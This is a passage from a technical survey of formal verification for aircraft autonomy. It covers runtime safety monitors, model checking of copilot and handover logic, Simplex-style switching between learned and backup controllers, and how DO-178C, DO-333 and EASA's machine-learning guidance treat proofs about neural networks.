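where V_x and V_y are the speed limits in the two directions and R is the largest turning radius. Suppose both limits are 15 metres per second, the aircraft turns at 0.5 radians per second and the monitor checks twice a second. The aircraft can travel 10.6 metres before the monitor notices that it has left the inner circle, and the turn may need another 85 metres. Checking ten times a second would save only about 8 metres. The speed limits are themselves a contract, so even this proof assumes something about its black box.

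An alarm can also be late by design. Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues, in *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, describe a monitor that GE Aviation built around an uncertified open-source autopilot. The monitor reports that the aircraft has crossed a virtual boundary, or geofence, only after detecting this in three consecutive position readings. NuSMV could easily check the counting, but the distance the aircraft covers before the alarm depends on its speed and on how often readings arrive.

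The engineers used NASA's CoCoSim tool to check six blocks of the design against contracts. CoCoSim proved four and returned counterexamples for the other two. The engineers had not properly limited the size of a geofence or allowed for the precision of positions near its edge. After they corrected the model's parameters, CoCoSim proved all the contracts.

Some of this proof can also be done in flight. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, start from a safety certificate, a function that is negative in every unsafe state and meets other conditions that guarantee the system never enters one. The certificate may itself be a neural network, and checking it over the whole state space can take too long. Their monitor checks it only for the states the system could reach soon. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and needs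 to give h seconds' warning, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a warning of 3 seconds, the monitor has 0.1 seconds to check the next 3.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a satellite rendezvous, not an aircraft.

### A rule-based copilot in nuXmv

Researchers have also checked decision logic much larger than the toy switch. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a software copilot for urban air taxis. It compares the positions from GPS, lidar and inertial sensors, warns the pilot if one seems unreliable, and suggests other landing sites after an aborted landing. The pilot makes the final decisions. The copilot consists of rules written in Soar, a language for modelling human-like reasoning, and contains no neural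 network.

The researchers first wrote contracts for the copilot and the pilot. The pilot's contract, for example, says that the pilot responds to every warning about a sensor. From these contracts they proved properties of the team, including that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. They then translated the Soar rules into nuXmv to check whether the copilot met its contract. Each rule became a line in a `case` expression. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing.

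nuXmv also needed a description of the aircraft. With completely free inputs, it returned impossible counterexamples, including one in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle. The researchers ruled these out with constraints based on a flight simulator, so the proofs depend on those constraints.

The project exposed nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, and one each in the requirements for the copilot and the pilot. In one design error, the copilot recommended switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable, although its contract required that check. The proofs about the team assumed that the copilot met its contract, so they could not reveal the error.

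The list of queries also has weaknesses. A wrong variable type caused nuXmv to prove properties that should have failed. One form of query, F (X p → q), is true if p is false at any later step, so proving it shows little about how the copilot responds to p. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also concede that some requirements had no exact equivalent in nuXmv, partly because the copilot's rules do not include the concept of a recommended sensor. They do not cover copilots that learn, leaving those for future work.

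### Handovers in NASA's ICAROUS

The logic that transfers control can also fail by never transferring it. Humphrey and Muñoz studied such a fault in ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for unmanned aircraft, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*. A decision module in ICAROUS selects handlers, such as those for take-off and landing, by priority and runs one at a time. The handler that starts the flight plan was not starting after take-off, so the developers had been running it manually.

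Humphrey and Muñoz used Spin, another model checker for finite systems, instead of NuSMV. They found three faults, each of which became visible only after they had fixed the one before:

1. The take-off handler never recorded that the aircraft was now in flight, so the next handler waited forever.
2. The flight-plan handler then started, but it kept restarting and setting the same plan again.
3. When landing interrupted that handler, the software marked it as finished without running its closing steps.

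They transferred the repairs to an experimental version of the code, which passed 43 of the project's 44 integration tests. The remaining test involved a traffic monitor that the model didn't include. Spin finished checking whether the aircraft reaches the last two waypoints in order, but it could not finish the check for all of them, because the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of temporal operators in a formula.

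NuSMV would probably have found the same faults, because the model is a single process with very few free choices. Humphrey and Muñoz chose Spin with a later version in mind, whose modules run in parallel and exchange messages.

### Monitors generated from temporal logic

An engineer can write the monitor by hand or generate it from a formula. Serbinowska, Potteiger and colleagues (2024) added generation from LTL formulas to BehaVerify in *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*. The tool converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run one step at a time. The monitor tracks which of the automaton's states are still possible. When none is left, the run has violated the formula.

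To check that a left turn never directly follows a right turn, the automaton only needs to record whether the last command was "right". If it was and the next command is "left", no state remains and the monitor raises the alarm.

Serbinowska and colleagues monitored a warning sign instead of the requirement that their simulated drone reach its target, because that requirement is a liveness property, which no finite run can refute. The drone normally moves two squares at a time. If it is about to hit an obstacle or reverse direction, a monitor makes it move only one square. The shorter move also breaks the endless back-and-forth that can keep the drone from its target.

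BehaVerify also translates the monitors into nuXmv, together with the drone's control logic. nuXmv proved that the drone with its monitors never hits an obstacle. It found a crash in the version without the obstacle monitor and an endless loop in the version without the reversal monitor. The liveness proof took about 25 minutes on a 9 × 9 grid, and the researchers did not complete it for any larger grid.

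They also compared their monitors with those from NASA's tool Copilot. The two were about equally fast, but Copilot's reversal monitor reported each violation one step late, after the drone had made the move. NuRV, an extension of nuXmv for runtime monitoring, can warn earlier because its monitors include a model of the system. But its smallest monitor took up 26 megabytes, compared with 582 kilobytes for BehaVerify's largest.

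A correct monitor in nuXmv doesn't guarantee that the program on board is correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool for Copilot that proves the generated C code matches the monitor's specification. NASA has flown monitors verified this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Randomised tests, not proofs, supported the claims that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

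### Runtime assurance in flight

Learned controllers have already flown within hand-built limits. DARPA reports that AI algorithms controlled the X-62 VISTA in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in 2023, and that such flights continued in 2024. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. The system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models.

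*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of Guardrails on the same aircraft. Guardrails is a safety filter, which adjusts unsafe commands instead of handing control to a backup. It completed all 14 test points between 9 and 20 September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The tests show that the filter works on a fast jet, but a human was flying, so they did not test it with a neural network's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a filter with a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62 VISTA.

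### Does switching defeat the purpose?

An early alarm gives the backup more room to recover, but it also interrupts flights that would have been safe. If the backup flies most of the time, the learned controller has little value. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently after the first alarm. Their design returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network to avoid the commands that caused the alarm. Retraining doesn't affect a safety proof that treats the network as a black box, but a proof that relies on a contract about the network's behavior requires checking that contract again.

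Returning control too readily causes another problem. In the small model, an alarm that flickers on and off makes the controllers alternate at every step. The engineer could require two quiet steps before the learned controller takes over again, with a Boolean variable `was_quiet` that records whether the previous step was free of alarms:

```
  next(was_quiet) := !alarm;
  next(mode) := case
    alarm     : backup;
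    was_quiet : learned;
    TRUE      : mode;
  esac;
```

This rule reduces switching by keeping the backup in command for at least two steps after each alarm. But the earlier fairness line no longer guarantees that control returns, because an alarm at every second step keeps the backup in command forever. The engineer now has to make a stronger assumption about the aircraft, that two quiet steps in a row keep occurring, with `FAIRNESS !alarm & was_quiet`.

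A more capable backup would make each handover less disruptive. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance, so the backup can be a neural network too. In their case study with groups of F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety argument then depends on the checking program and its model of the aircraft.

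Filters address this most directly, because they can leave safe commands alone and change unsafe ones only as much as necessary. They also leave less for NuSMV to check, since a filter calculates its corrections with continuous quantities and may have no discrete handover. For designs that switch, NuSMV can verify that the logic returns control under a stated assumption, but finding out how often the alarm will sound requires simulations or flights with the actual network.

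## What proof do aviation authorities accept?

Before a monitor, a switch or a network can fly on a passenger aircraft, an aviation authority has to accept the evidence that it is safe. For airborne software, manufacturers usually produce that evidence by following DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the standard. Most of its objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests.

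### From a requirement to a test

A safety assessment of the aircraft system first assigns the software a level according to the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision, with both outcomes |
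| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no requirement |

The repaired toy autopilot shows how the chain works. The top-level requirement is that heading mode is selected whenever the autopilot is on. From this, an engineer derives a more detailed requirement: on engagement, select heading mode if the heading switch has not left it selected. The code then implements the detailed requirement:

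```
if (engaging && !new_hdg)
    hdg = true;
else
    hdg = new_hdg;
```

Engineers record the links between requirements and code in both directions, which helps them find requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement. In the second case, either somebody forgot to write the requirement or the code shouldn't be there.

The tests come from the requirements, not from the code. After running them, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. At level A, this `if` needs at least three tests:

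| Engaging? | Heading mode already selected? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | no | false |
| yes | yes | false |

The first two tests differ only in the first condition, and the first and third differ only in the second, so each condition has changed the result on its own. Full coverage shows that tests written from the requirements reached all of the code, which makes hidden extra behaviour less likely but doesn't prove that the code is right.

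### What DO-333 allows

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal proof for some objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. The method must be sound, and the applicant has to justify every assumption. The analysis of the Effector Blender was unsound, so it would not qualify. The toy model's assumption that nobody presses both switches at once would need separate evidence about the hardware.

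A NuSMV proof best supports the objective that the detailed design complies with higher-level requirements. NuSMV checks a model of the design, so a proof can replace tests of the program only with a further argument that the property still holds after the design is translated into source code and then machine code. Even then, some tests on the real hardware remain necessary. In a slide deck on the value of formal methods, Collins Aerospace (2019) answers "Maybe (see DO-333)" to whether they satisfy certification objectives and "Some, but not all" to whether they eliminate testing.

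Structural coverage does not apply to a proof that runs no tests, so DO-333 sets other conditions where proof replaces testing. The proof must cover each requirement completely, and the requirements together must specify an output for every input condition. The applicant must also look for unintended data flows and for code that can never run. The condition that the requirements cover every input addresses the weakness of the NuSMV projects, whose engineers had no measure of when they had checked enough properties.

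Miller describes a case in which an authority accepted a proof, though of security rather than airworthiness. The AAMP7G, a Rockwell Collins microprocessor, keeps programs with different security classifications apart on one chip. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency compared the formal model with the processor's microcode line by line. The certification authorities then reran the proof on their own premises with a trusted copy of the theorem prover ACL2, and the chip received its certificate in May 2005. Most of the human effort went into checking that the model matched the device, which no model checker can do.

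### Qualifying a model checker

An engineer who uses NuSMV only to find errors early, and still runs every required test, doesn't need to show that NuSMV is reliable. But if a NuSMV proof replaces a review or a test, an error in NuSMV could leave a design error undetected. Miller notes that the tool must then be qualified.

DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels. The strictest, level 1, is for tools such as code generators that could insert an error into level A software. A model checker can miss an error but not insert one, so it normally falls under level 5. If the applicant also uses its proofs to justify dropping some other activity, the tool needs level 4 for level A and B software.

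At level 5, the applicant states what the tool must do in the project and tests one fixed version against that statement in the environment where the engineers will use it. For NuSMV, the statement would have to include the check for dead-end states. The programs that translate Simulink diagrams into NuSMV's language would need qualification too. Level 4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed, which is harder to assemble for a research tool more than twenty years old, even when the source code is public.

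Miller suggests an alternative: a separate, highly trusted checker that confirms each result. For an invariant P, the model checker could output a condition Inv that satisfies

$$I \Rightarrow Inv, \qquad Inv \wedge T \Rightarrow Inv', \qquad Inv \Rightarrow P$$

where Inv′ is the same condition one step later. The checker has to consider only the initial states and single steps, however the model checker found Inv. In the repaired toy model, the requirement ap → hdg itself serves as Inv. The applicant would then qualify the small checker instead of NuSMV. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities: a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

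### Where a network breaks the chain

The code for one layer of a ReLU network is short:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    s = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < m; j++)
        s += W[i][j] * x[j];
    if (s > 0) h[i] = s;
    else       h[i] = 0;
}
```

A single test in which one ReLU is active and another is inactive executes every statement and gives every decision both outcomes. Because each decision has only one condition, the test also meets the level A coverage criterion. It would achieve the same coverage if W and b contained random numbers. Writing a separate `if` statement for each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network would help very little, because the tests would have to produce only 600 outcomes, while the network may have an enormous number of activation patterns.

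A neural network's behaviour is in its weights, which the code that runs the network treats as data. DO-178C requires engineers to verify data that a program loads, but they can do this only if somebody knows the right value of each item, and no requirement specifies the weight between two particular units. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, says the main contrast with conventional software is that people design conventional code so that others can audit it and trace it to functional requirements, whereas a learned design isn't directly traceable to functional needs.

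After training, the network's weights and layout describe exactly what the program should compute, so engineers can still verify the code against that description as usual. However, the link from the weights to the system's requirements is missing.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA replaces this link with what it calls learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines this as planned and systematic work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the trained model performs well enough on data it was not trained on. Issue 02 sets new objectives for the data, the training and the trained model, and relies on existing software guidance for the program that runs the finished network.

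The applicant must define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the network is meant to work. For ACAS Xu, this could be the ranges of the five inputs, and for a camera it would include weather and light. Issue 02 then calls for a performance evaluation covering all pairs of the domain's parameters. That criterion is weak on its own. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs is divided into five bands, there are 3,125 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones contain every pair of bands. An error that depends on three or more inputs could lie in any of the other 3,100. A separate stability objective is more demanding because the applicant must verify, across the whole domain, how the network responds to small fluctuations such as sensor noise.

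Issue 02 covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and sets first objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses no labels. EASA will initially accept no machine-learning component that includes items of level A or B, and with unsupervised learning it will accept only level D. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside the component. A learned control law whose failure could cause a crash is therefore out of scope, however good the proof. A verified monitor and backup around the network may change the consequences of a failure, but the applicant would have to show this in the safety assessment of the whole system.

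EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems, such as ACAS Xu, assist a person who decides and acts. Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees them and can override them. A learned control law in a piloted aircraft would fit this level. Level 3 systems have full authority, with remote monitoring or no human involvement.

These papers are non-binding guidance, but they already affect certification. According to its AI roadmap, EASA has applied them to projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the ordinary rules don't cover. The UK regulator, the CAA, has consulted on such a condition because it considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

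Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A planned second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

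EASA's guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which was released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The network that flew with two light aircraft, and that Marabou later checked, was trained with this method. The proposed issue also adds symbolic AI and Level 3.

### What EASA expects from formal methods

Issue 02 mentions formal methods for two purposes. The first is robustness, by which EASA means acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions, including inputs at or beyond the edge of the design domain and inputs chosen to mislead the network. EASA calls formal methods promising for this purpose but says they are limited to local evaluations in current research. It suggests using them to search for misleading inputs, which engineers can add to the training data. Engineers would then be using the verifier to produce test cases,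 and would receive no credit for its proofs.

The second purpose is to show that the network keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the on-board computer, for example from floating-point to fixed-point numbers. Here EASA expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary. Suppose a verifier proves that the conversion changes each ACAS Xu score by at most ε. The winning score can then rise by ε while another falls by ε, so the advisory is certain to stay the same only where

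$$s_{\text{second}} - s_{\text{lowest}} > 2\varepsilon$$

Near the boundaries between advisories, where the gap is smaller, the applicant would need a separate argument that either advisory is safe.

EASA's caution follows a study that was more optimistic. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined how formal methods could support learning assurance, with an emphasis on neural networks. Its use case, as Collins Aerospace (2023) explains, was an estimator of remaining useful life, which predicts how long a component will last. Collins also supplied networks of this type to the verification competition VNN-COMP, with three kinds of property:

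- **Robustness:** a small change in the sensor readings may change the estimate only slightly.
- **Monotonicity:** if an indicator of wear rises, the estimated life must not rise with it.
- **If-then:** when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

The study proposed formal methods as a means of compliance for several key objectives, and Collins says EASA validated these objectives. EASA says on the page for its later research project, MLEAP, that the study identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet objectives of the concept paper.

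The properties help explain why Issue 02 is more cautious. In the competition benchmark, each robustness or monotonicity property applies only around one recorded set of readings, so proofs around a thousand such sets leave the rest of the domain unverified. The phrase "limited to local evaluations" still describes camera networks well, but it is out of date for small networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties P1 to P4 cover wide regions, and three verifiers decided every query about them in 2025. ForMuLA also doesn't address the closed loop, since an estimate of a component's remaining life doesn't steer the aircraft and so doesn't affect the next set of readings. MLEAP moved closer to flight by choosing ACAS Xu as one of its three use cases.

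### The joint standard and the United States

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to fill the gap between the existing standards for systems and for software. The 2025 presentation described a seventh draft, which had drawn about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

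The first issue applies up to level C and covers only supervised learning that ends before the network enters service, so it excludes adaptive controllers. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a preparatory report on it in June 2027.

The presentation describes a performance-based approach, in which safety means reaching set thresholds with an accepted error rate. It gives formal methods no separate role. The thresholds need to be defined carefully, because an average over all states would hide the ACAS Xu networks' lower rate of agreement with their tables in states where the tables advised a turn. A proof that no error occurs in a critical region could complement the threshold, if the authority accepts it as evidence.

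The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and sets no certification objectives for applicants, so it contains none that a formal proof could satisfy. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and sets no upper level of criticality comparable to EASA's.

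Research for the FAA points to a route that depends less on tracing. Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE, apply an approach called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. An applicant argues for three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs.
- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
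- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A network verifier can directly support the case for correctness, because it covers all inputs in a region without anyone having to explain what each weight is for. Innocuity is harder to show. An engineer can find and examine a function in hand-written code that no requirement calls for, but in a network the same weights produce the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. The applicant therefore has to look for harm across the whole input domain, using properties that somebody must first think to write down.
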